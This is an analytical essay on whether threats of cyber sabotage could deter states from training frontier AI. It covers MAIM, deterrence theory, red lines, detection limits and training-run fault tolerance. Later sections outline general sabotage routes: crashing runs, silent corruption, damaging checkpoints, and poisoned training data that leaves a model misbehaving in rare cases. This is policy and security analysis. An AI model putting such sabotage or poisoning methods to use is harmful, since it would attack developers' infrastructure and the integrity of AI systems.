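# Can Threats of Cyber Sabotage Stop States from Training Frontier AI?

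## Coercive threats and the proposal to use them against AI projects

A state that fears a rival's artificial intelligence program could threaten to sabotage the training of a model unless the rival stops it. Hackers would do most of the sabotage by breaking into the computers that run the training or into the equipment around them. The state that makes the threat is called the coercer, and its rival is the target. Since March 2025, strategists, mostly American, have debated whether such threats would be wise and whether they could keep governments from racing toward AI far more capable than people.

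Much of the argument concerns one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks). Such an exercise is far short of a policy, and even further short of a threat to Beijing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state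 that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack.

### Deterrence, compellence and sabotage

Much of the vocabulary for such threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something, called deterrence, from threats meant to make an adversary do something, which he called "compellence". He illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across someone's path is deterring, because the other driver must then decide whether to crash. A driver who wants to make a parked car move has a harder job. Threatening to ram it isn't enough, because the driver can still brake. The threat works only if the approaching car is going too fast to stop, so that only the person in the parked car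 can prevent the collision.

Schelling drew several practical differences from this. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out. A compellent threat needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply. The demand "go back" is also less clear than "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far. And because the surest way to commit to an action is often to begin it, the coercer may have to apply pressure until the target gives in, so it needs a kind of pressure that it can itself endure for that long.

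The same distinction applies to AI. "Never start a training run of that kind" is deterrence, while "Stop the run you have going" is compellence. A demand to stop also raises the questions of when the target must comply, whether it may keep its checkpoints (the saved copies from which a run can restart), and whether it may try again next year with a smaller model. The same demand can change from deterrence to compellence on the day the run begins. Since AI companies train one model after another, a coercer will seldom find the target between training runs, and many threats described as deterrence would be compellence from the target's point of view.

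A second distinction is between denial and punishment. Denial makes the forbidden act fail, while punishment makes the target suffer elsewhere for attempting it, even if the act succeeds. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), uses American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the military example of deterrence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.) Weapons that help Taiwan sink a landing fleet are a form of denial. Economic sanctions are a form of punishment, since they could make China regret the invasion even if it took the island. In the AI case, ruining the training run is denial, and attacking the target's banks or ports in response to the run would be punishment.

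A threat of punishment can also target a data center. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts that on April 3, 2026, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a video with satellite imagery of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. The demand had nothing to do with AI. Iran had picked a target that the United States valued and could not easily hide. Iran had also shown the month before that it could hit data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones had directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third facility in Bahrain.

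Those strikes bear on credibility, the target's belief that the coercer can and will carry out the threat. People who write about threats tend to focus on credibility and neglect assurance, the target's belief that the coercer will leave it alone if it complies. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't." He pointed out that an enemy who believes an attack is coming regardless has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it faster. Miguel Alberto Gomez, in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, likewise lists reassurance among the four requirements for coercion, along with a clearly communicated threat, a suitable balance of losses and gains for the target, and a credible coercer.

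States can also use sabotage without making a threat. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, describes coercion in Schelling's sense as a violent kind of communication about intentions and commitment. Schelling used the term "brute force" for simply taking or destroying what one wants, without asking the adversary to decide anything. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, was much closer to brute force. It altered the centrifuges' speed while showing their operators normal readings. Gomez credits it with real physical damage but counts it as a failure of coercion. This is unsurprising, because victims who blame the damage on faulty machinery won't see it as a demand to stop enriching uranium.

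So whether sabotage works and whether threats of sabotage work are separate questions that need different evidence. An attack might set an AI project back six months and leave its government more determined to continue. A threat that worked perfectly would cause no damage, because the government would decide not to start the training run.

### What a training run needs, and what an exploit is

A frontier training run is the months-long computation that produces a leading AI model. The model is a very long list of numbers, which start out more or less random. Software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted what comes next, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with each new batch. Later stages use much the same machinery but reward the model for solving problems.

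The buildings are large because training requires so much arithmetic. In round numbers, chosen for illustration, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years on one specialized chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand such chips could finish in a little under four months if they worked together, which is difficult because they have to exchange results constantly and a fault in one place can hold up the others. Each chip draws roughly a kilowatt and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the run depends on a large, steady supply of electricity and on cooling that never stops for long. It also depends on a fast network between the chips, software that coordinates them and saves checkpoints, and a fairly small group of engineers who watch the model's measured performance, replace what breaks and decide when to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

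An attacker could in principle aim at any of these. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier AI development is highly vulnerable. They write that it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and the supply chain for the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. There is disagreement about how much lasting harm an attack could do to a training run that can restart from a checkpoint.

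To reach any of this through a network, an attacker usually needs an exploit, which is a working method of using a flaw in software or hardware to break into a system. An exploit for one product may not work on a competing product, or on next month's version of the same one, and it loses its value once somebody fixes the flaw. A state can display a missile at a parade and still use it the next day, but an exploit may stop working after the state shows it to its target, because the target can then fix the flaw.

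### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and ask what happens when one state is about to become the only one to have it. If that state keeps control of the system, it might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it doesn't, the superintelligence endangers everyone. Because both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project rather than wait to see whether the state keeps control.

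Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons quickly, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. The pace worries them more than any particular weapon, because such a state could field each new breakthrough before anyone had countered the last one. They don't think promises would help. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

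The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but the proposal holds that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into that kind of gap. In a recursion, AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, each generation building the next, whereas today AI helps human researchers. Once a state had automated the researchers, it could add more of them by adding chips, and a lead of a few months might become one that no rival could close. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. The proposal depends heavily on a recursion producing such a lead. If AI gains arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, as the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, no single project looks like one that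 a rival must stop whatever the consequences.

The further claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage leads to the prediction that states will sabotage them. Deterrence also requires that a state considering a dash for superintelligence expect the sabotage and decide that the attempt isn't worth making. The "mutual" in the name means that each power both threatens its rival's projects and faces threats to its own.

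The threatened response comes as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of actions from mild to severe.

| Rung | What the coercer does | What the target experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the rival's AI projects | Nothing directly, though the coercer learns whether to go further |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades a project | A model that comes out late or weak, with no obvious culprit |
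| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the work of a data center | A halted run, and the knowledge that someone attacked it |
| Kinetic strike | Attacks data centers with physical weapons | Lost buildings and chips |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks assets unrelated to AI | Harm well outside the AI program |

Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The target gets a chance to back down, and the coercer, which can't be sure that gentler measures will work, can try them before harsher ones. He also notes that the last step moves from denial, through sabotage and strikes on data centers, to punishment, through hostilities against other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think the early steps are also a way to communicate. Where other communication has failed, the coercer can use a mild attack to show the target that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage is poorly suited to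 this because, if it stays hidden, the target may blame its own engineers for the disappointing model.

Much of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is meant to keep this arrangement from leading to war. States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should put large data centers far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people. They should threaten destabilizing projects, with an intelligence recursion as the leading example, but not ordinary uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add continuing talks about where the red lines lie (the acts that a coercer says will trigger its response) and, in the more stable versions of the arrangement, transparency and inspection.

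Under the proposal, states should also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because a rival that expects to lose the ability to sabotage a project has a reason to attack it now. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their defenses against each other's missiles.

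Otherwise MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, works by retaliation. Each side keeps enough well-protected weapons to answer a first strike with a devastating second one, so neither gains by shooting first. Under MAIM, the sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, when the rival has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call MAIM preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also argue that it can work without attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), because the risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive whoever the saboteur is. Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

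A state can threaten nuclear retaliation for as long as it has the weapons, but a threat to preempt a rival's AI project works only until the project succeeds. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about what superintelligence can do, a state that waits until its rival has a working superintelligence may have nothing left to threaten it with.

MAIM is also a forecast and a recommendation at the same time, and its proponents move between the two. In the paper, MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed from the week of the paper's release, the same proponents expect that it "will become the default regime", which puts it in the future. A few lines later comes advice: the United States "must make clear" that any destabilizing AI project by a rival will provoke retaliation, and should expand its cyberattack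 capabilities accordingly. (The word they use there is "retaliation", though what they describe is preemption.)

The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad, and vice versa. States might sabotage each other's projects constantly, with no agreed escalation ladder and no talks, and deter nobody. There is little evidence that the forecast is already true. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why the world did not already see threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr, writing after the proposal's first round of criticism, found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking along these lines. The Iranian strikes of 2026 don't settle the question, since they were part of a war about other things. Covert sabotage would leave little public trace, so there may be more of it than anyone outside the intelligence services knows, but a threat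 can't deter until it reaches the target's leaders.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the separation more carefully than the op-ed did. They argue that rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project whether or not anyone had written about MAIM, so critics who object to the danger of escalation are mostly objecting to the race itself. The proposals are meant to reduce that danger. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower bar for success than the word "deterrence" implies. Even a state determined to race might choose less risky methods if the threat applies to the riskiest ones. It would have to divert resources from research to protection, and it would reveal its intentions to rivals if it refused every demand for openness. These effects would be real, but they would not satisfy a government that adopted MAIM to prevent superintelligence.

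### Seven conditions for a threat that deters

Abecassis doubts that MAIM as proposed would deter effectively or stably, and he reaches that view with a checklist that is useful whatever one makes of his verdict. He assembled it from the established literature on deterrence, including Mazarr's own earlier work. In plain words, a threat deters when:

1. The target cannot do what the coercer fears without crossing the red line.
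2. The coercer can detect it when the target crosses the line.
3. The coercer can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The target believes that the coercer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the coercer is willing to carry it out, despite what doing so would cost the coercer.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain by going ahead.
7. The target's leaders respond to costs and benefits, even if imperfectly.

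The list omits assurance, the promise not to attack a state that complies. This matters little for pure deterrence because, as Schelling observed, the threat usually implies that promise, and each year without an attack confirms it. To stop a training run already under way, the coercer has to make the promise separately, set a deadline, and make both believable to a government whose computers it has just threatened to sabotage.

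## Drawing the red line and detecting a violation

A government that wants to forbid a rival's training run first has to learn that the run exists. Without an agreement that admits inspectors, it has only its own intelligence: satellite photographs, records of chip and electricity purchases, intercepted messages, stolen files, and information from employees willing to talk. From these it must work out where the computing happens, whether the chips there are being used to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers, how capable the new model will be, and how much time is left to make a threat before it is too late. If the government demands that the rival stop a run, it must also be able to tell whether the run has stopped, because otherwise it can't keep a promise to spare a rival that complies.

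Satellites help much more with locating a data center than with determining its purpose, because a hall full of chips needs similar power and cooling whether it trains a model or serves one. The distinction is difficult even when a company helps by logging its computing jobs, and a coercer working from outside would have no such logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, so that outsiders can audit how much computing goes to research. They think a company could cheat the basic version too easily, but that extra auditing might hold the error to about 6%.

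### Candidate red lines

| Red line | When the target crosses it | What a rival can see from outside | How exactly a rival can state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | Often long before the run | Construction, power supply, cooling | Exactly, in chips or megawatts |
| Amount of computation | During the run | Little beyond the site's total capacity | Exactly, as a number of operations |
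| Tested capability | After some or all of the training | Nothing, unless the model or its scores leak | Only as well as the tests measure the danger |
| Intelligence recursion | Shortly before the feared result | Perhaps a change in what the researchers do | Clearly for full automation, poorly for anything less |

In general, the earlier and more visible a line is, the more harmless activity it forbids. David Abecassis of MIRI would still draw it at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, because a rival could monitor either one. He concedes that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. The target would also have to give up much of an industry. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the compute spending of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter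 of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Spending on that scale is hard to hide, but the total doesn't show whether a rival would want to forbid any particular training run.

A limit on computation looks more exact but is hard for a rival to check. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI. A rival can't see operations, so it has to estimate them from the number of chips, their speed and the time they spend on one run, and that time is mostly invisible. A run of 10^26 operations that keeps 10,000 chips busy for almost four months would take 100,000 of the same chips about twelve days. In overhead images, the larger site looks much the same whether its chips spend those twelve days on a forbidden run or on work for customers.

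In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind the company's models had typically been too high. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computation. Vladimir Nesov, who had published such estimates, replied in the thread by lowering his guess for one family of Claude models from about 50,000 chips' worth of computing to about 25,000.

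An intelligence service may have better information than Nesov, but an error in this direction is a problem for a coercer. If good models take less computation than outsiders thought, a run that matters can be smaller than the one they are looking for. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a legal threshold of 10^25. A coercer could also lower its red line to 10^25, but 10,000 chips would then cross it in twelve days, and many more sites would be large enough to come under suspicion.

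Computation still matters despite Kaplan's figures. He wrote about most of the models, and Nesov suspects that the strongest ones used more. Nesov reasons that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. Matching a given model therefore requires some minimum amount of computation at any given time, though that minimum keeps falling. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. A rival that watches data centers can therefore learn roughly which companies are able to compete at the frontier, but not what they are currently training.

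Tested capability is closer to what a coercer fears, but it is the hardest of these things to measure from abroad. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for AI companies based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan's reply, as described by 机器之心, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning, scored higher on an index that combines many tests (149 against 137). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure.

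These arguments concern companies measuring their own models. A foreign government would have to steal the measurements, and it would want them before the model was finished. Abecassis points out that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software, and that its abilities can grow considerably after training as people build better tools around it. He also doubts that a red line could single out dangerous abilities, because a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too, whether or not anyone intended it.

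### Misleading signs and hidden models

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the most sustained case that MAIM requires too much of intelligence services. He thinks the proposal relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers as signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed for considerably less than American frontier models cost and released in January 2025. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Kaplan's figures are stronger evidence for the same point because they concern a company that people in the field were already watching closely.

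Arnold's other objections vary in strength. He worries that progress will come in bursts too short for anyone to detect, interpret and answer. That depends on how fast a recursion would be, which nobody knows. He also counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, with more in Europe, many of them spread over several sites. That gives a rival's spies many places to watch, though fewer of them matter if only a few of the labs can afford a leading training run. A more important problem may be that China can see into American labs more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones. Arnold too finds security at Western labs lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own population. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese firms release openly, but these are poor evidence about unreleased ones.

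His remaining objection is that monitoring is itself provocative. A spy who copies files to learn how far a project has come may also be stealing the means to catch up, and the victim can't easily tell whether that is happening. So as a government gets better at detecting violations this way, it will also look more like it is stealing. Each side also has reason to hide its progress and spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

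Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself, as they do the danger of escalation. That is a fair defense of their proposal, but it doesn't improve the information a coercer needs for a threat to work.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies can hide a great deal from the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plan to release and that appeared to be stronger than its best public one, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the released ones. Some of the people involved want to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

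Kaplan's post quantified the gap between internal and released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capabilities index, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. This 6.9-point difference is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when internal models are included. A rival that judged American AI only by released models would therefore have underestimated its capabilities and missed the acceleration.

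But an intelligence service may see what the public can't. One reporter found more than two dozen people willing to talk, so a government with money, hackers and years of preparation can presumably find a few. The disclosures show that products are a poor guide to a project. We can't tell from them how well Beijing knows what Anthropic has, or what Washington knows about the equivalent models in China.

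### Whether recursion is too late a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja's leading candidate for the red line is intelligence recursion, which would forbid very little. Abecassis thinks it is also the last point at which anyone could react. In his view, an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, may be very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A coercer that waited for recursion would have to monitor its rival with extraordinary accuracy and respond almost immediately.

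Hendrycks and Khoja rely here on most projections, which have a recursion taking months to years. They present Abecassis as expecting days to weeks, but in his essay he gives no figure and mentions only that others find it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to answer. Even if a recursion takes months, the coercer uses up some of that time noticing it, persuading its own leaders, making a demand and giving the target time to comply.

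A violation may also have no clear start. Strategists use "salami slicing" to mean taking something forbidden in pieces too small for any one of them to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A company that hands slightly more of its research to AI each month never takes a single step that its rivals could identify as crossing the red line.

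Something like this is already happening. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. So Anthropic hasn't crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's line, but it is hard to say at what point before that line a rival should object.

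METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to establish how far along Anthropic was, with the company's cooperation. Its staff worked there for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the most sensitive evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

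Anthropic was also unsure how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August it told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the same report as adding that it "seems plausible" the company did exceed that factor. Anthropic was applying a numerical threshold, with its own records and staff to draw on and every reason to get the answer right. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from the partial information it could steal.

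However, these findings favor Hendrycks and Khoja on speed. An acceleration that outsiders can measure over a year, before full automation, gives rivals a good deal of warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursion less than a year away. A government that reads METR's work knows roughly what is coming and when, but it can't name a day on which the target broke a rule.

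### Vague lines and the demand for openness

Deterrence may not require precise red lines announced in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Courts also routinely enforce vague standards like "reasonable". States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, though Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold for a rival to know what to avoid.

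The power grid example only partly supports using an ambiguous red line for AI. Something other than ambiguity may explain why nobody has attacked the grid. More importantly, a blackout is obvious and an attacker knows when it is about to cause one, so the ambiguity is about how much damage would bring a response. With AI, both sides may be unsure whether the line has been crossed at all, and no court exists to weigh the evidence before an attack. An ambiguous line can still usefully make leaders cautious well short of recursion. But it works poorly for a demand to stop, because a target that doesn't know what would count as stopping can't comply even if it wants to.

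Better information would help with all of this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency from their rivals, including inspection. Abecassis finds this circular, because the coercer threatens to respond when the target crosses a red line but can't see the crossing without the transparency that the threat was supposed to secure. He suggests the coercer could avoid this by threatening things other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, until the target provides that transparency. He considers this close to blackmail and apparently without precedent, and would want to examine very carefully whatever the target revealed under such pressure.

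A coercer that can't see a forbidden training run could instead treat secrecy itself as the violation, since it would know if a rival turned its inspectors away. Hendrycks and Khoja lean in this direction when they treat a refusal of all transparency as confirmation of hostile intentions. But harmless projects have secrets too. Anthropic invited METR in and then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. If a company does that to a friendly nonprofit in its own country, its refusal to open up to a rival government would be weak evidence that it was hiding a bid for dominance.

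### How often an alarm would be right

The cost of poor information is easier to see with numbers, and these are purely illustrative. Suppose a coercer thinks there is a 5% chance that a given site hosts a forbidden run. Its analysts raise an alarm at 80% of the sites that do host one, and also, mistakenly, at 10% of the sites that don't. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(run | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

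Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 would host a forbidden run, and the analysts would catch 40 of them. They would also raise 95 false alarms among the other 950. About 70% of their alarms would be false, even though they detect four violations in five, because harmless sites are so much more common.

A coercer that attacked on every alarm would therefore mostly attack sites that had obeyed it. Arnold gives an example of how this might come about: American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. False alarms also weaken the threat before anyone carries it out. In the illustration, a government that starts a forbidden run faces an 80% chance of attack, and one that abstains still faces 10%. Crossing the line adds 70 percentage points of risk, which is a lot, but abstaining no longer buys safety.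 (Arnold also fears that such doubts could push either side to strike first.)

The result depends heavily on what the coercer believed beforehand. If it had started at 50% instead of 5%, the same alarm would leave it 89% sure. Officials who already expect a rival to dash for superintelligence will treat an alarm as near proof, while less worried colleagues would set it aside. The target has no good way to know which group is in charge.

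Waiting for a second alarm before attacking makes the coercer much less likely to hit a harmless site. If the two alarms are independent, the chance that the site is in violation rises from 30% after one alarm to 77% after two. A harmless site's risk of attack falls from 10% to 1%, and a violator's falls from 80% to 64%, so crossing the line still adds 63 percentage points to the risk. The drawbacks are that a violator is more likely to escape and that the coercer loses whatever time the second alarm takes. Independence is also hard to achieve. If two agencies infer a training run from the same electricity contract, their alarms count as only one. A coercer would want different kinds of evidence, such as a building's power use and the private messages of the people working in it, but Arnold expects the target to mistake the collection of those messages for theft.

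## What a cyberattack could do to a training run, and how surely

If a coercer correctly identifies a forbidden training run, a cyberattack could interrupt the run, quietly make the model worse, destroy equipment the run needs, or leave the developers unsure whether they can trust the model. The target could lose anywhere from a few hours to perhaps half a year, and the coercer usually can't promise in advance how long the delay will be.

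Hendrycks and colleagues think the target has a lot to fear, partly because a bid for superintelligence would be centralized in a few sites that depend on cooling systems, nearby power plants and staff whom a rival could pressure. They add that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so an attacker could make a model slightly worse without the damage looking unusual. David Abecassis of MIRI answers that developers track a model's performance closely while it trains, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end and could then go back to a version from before the attack. Engineers at Meta and at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have published detailed records of how their own training runs fail, which help in assessing both arguments.

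### Crashes are routine

In most large runs, no chip can begin the next step until all the others are ready, so one broken chip can stop tens of thousands. *MoFa* (2025), which presents a method for predicting the speed of large training runs, describes the usual remedy. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint containing the model's weights, the internal state of the training software and the seeds of its random number generators. When a machine fails, the system isolates it, reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

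Developers get a lot of practice recovering from interruptions. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and engineers had to do significant manual work just three times.

Newer systems lose less time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% over three months on 9,600 chips. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every step, using less than 0.9% of the running time. It spreads the copies so that one fault is unlikely to take out both a machine and its backup, and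 it keeps spare machines switched on and tested. When a failure produces a clear error message, the system typically detects it in about a minute and finds the faulty machine within 15 minutes.

An attacker who causes one crash has therefore done very little. Larger runs are somewhat more vulnerable, because they fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes, or 8,000 times in 100 days. With ordinary methods each restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes in every 18 for training. If an attacker could double the failure rate, the run would fail every 9 minutes, before a 10-minute restart could finish, and would make no progress.

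That supports the claim that big centralized runs are fragile. But the ordinary methods didn't work well enough for Meta either, so its engineers changed them. In the new design, the chips form groups, and when one group fails the others keep training. The stall shrinks from 10 minutes to 3, and useful time rises from 44% to 80%. Doubling the failure rate would now cut useful time to roughly two thirds, which would slow the run but not stop it.

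If failures suddenly doubled, engineers would also look for the cause. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test their diagnostic tool, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Failures are harder to predict. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, examined 751 measurements taken around the time of ten chip failures and found none that reliably warned of all ten.

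All these figures come from accidents or from tests that imitate them, and accidents mostly affect one machine at a time. A capable attacker could make many machines fail at once, or damage the checkpoints as well as the run. Copies of the checkpoints at another site would limit the loss, though moving and reloading terabytes of data takes time. A developer without such copies might have to restart training from the beginning.

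### Corruption and distrust

Quiet corruption worries engineers more than crashes do, Wan and colleagues explain, because the chips combine their results at every step, so one machine's wrong result can spread into the whole model and then be hard to trace. This happens by accident when a faulty chip miscalculates without reporting an error. At Meta, 37 of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-chip job involved numerical problems of this kind. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to multiple days.

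In one of these cases, 32 neighboring numbers in a model of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those numbers to identify the machine that held them. Finding so small a fault in so large a model supports Abecassis's position. However, a log contains only the corruption that somebody noticed, and an attacker, unlike a faulty chip, would try to keep the corruption small.

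Developers usually use results from smaller models to forecast how well a large model should predict text, so a big shortfall invites an investigation. A shortfall within the normal range escapes notice, but it leaves the target with nearly the model it wanted, which is a poor result for a coercer trying to prevent the model altogether. Covert corruption looks more useful for slowing a rival in an ordinary commercial or military race, where making the rival's model even slightly worse helps the attacker.

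Training is unpredictable, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but developers choose some of that unpredictability. Fast software often adds numbers in a varying order, which gives slightly different results each time. Meta's engineers can switch to a slower mode in which the same job always gives the same answer, run a job in that mode on many machines, and look for any machine whose answer differs. When ByteDance's engineers change the software, they sometimes rerun a few steps and check that the results match the originals bit for bit. These checks make it much harder for an attacker to interfere with the computing undetected.

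These checks would miss tampered training data, because a model trained on it without computing errors would pass them all. The model might behave normally in tests but badly in rare circumstances, and the developers might be unable to rule out tampering. It would then be unclear when recovery was complete. The developers could retrain from a checkpoint saved before the earliest suspected break-in, but they would need to know when the break-in happened.

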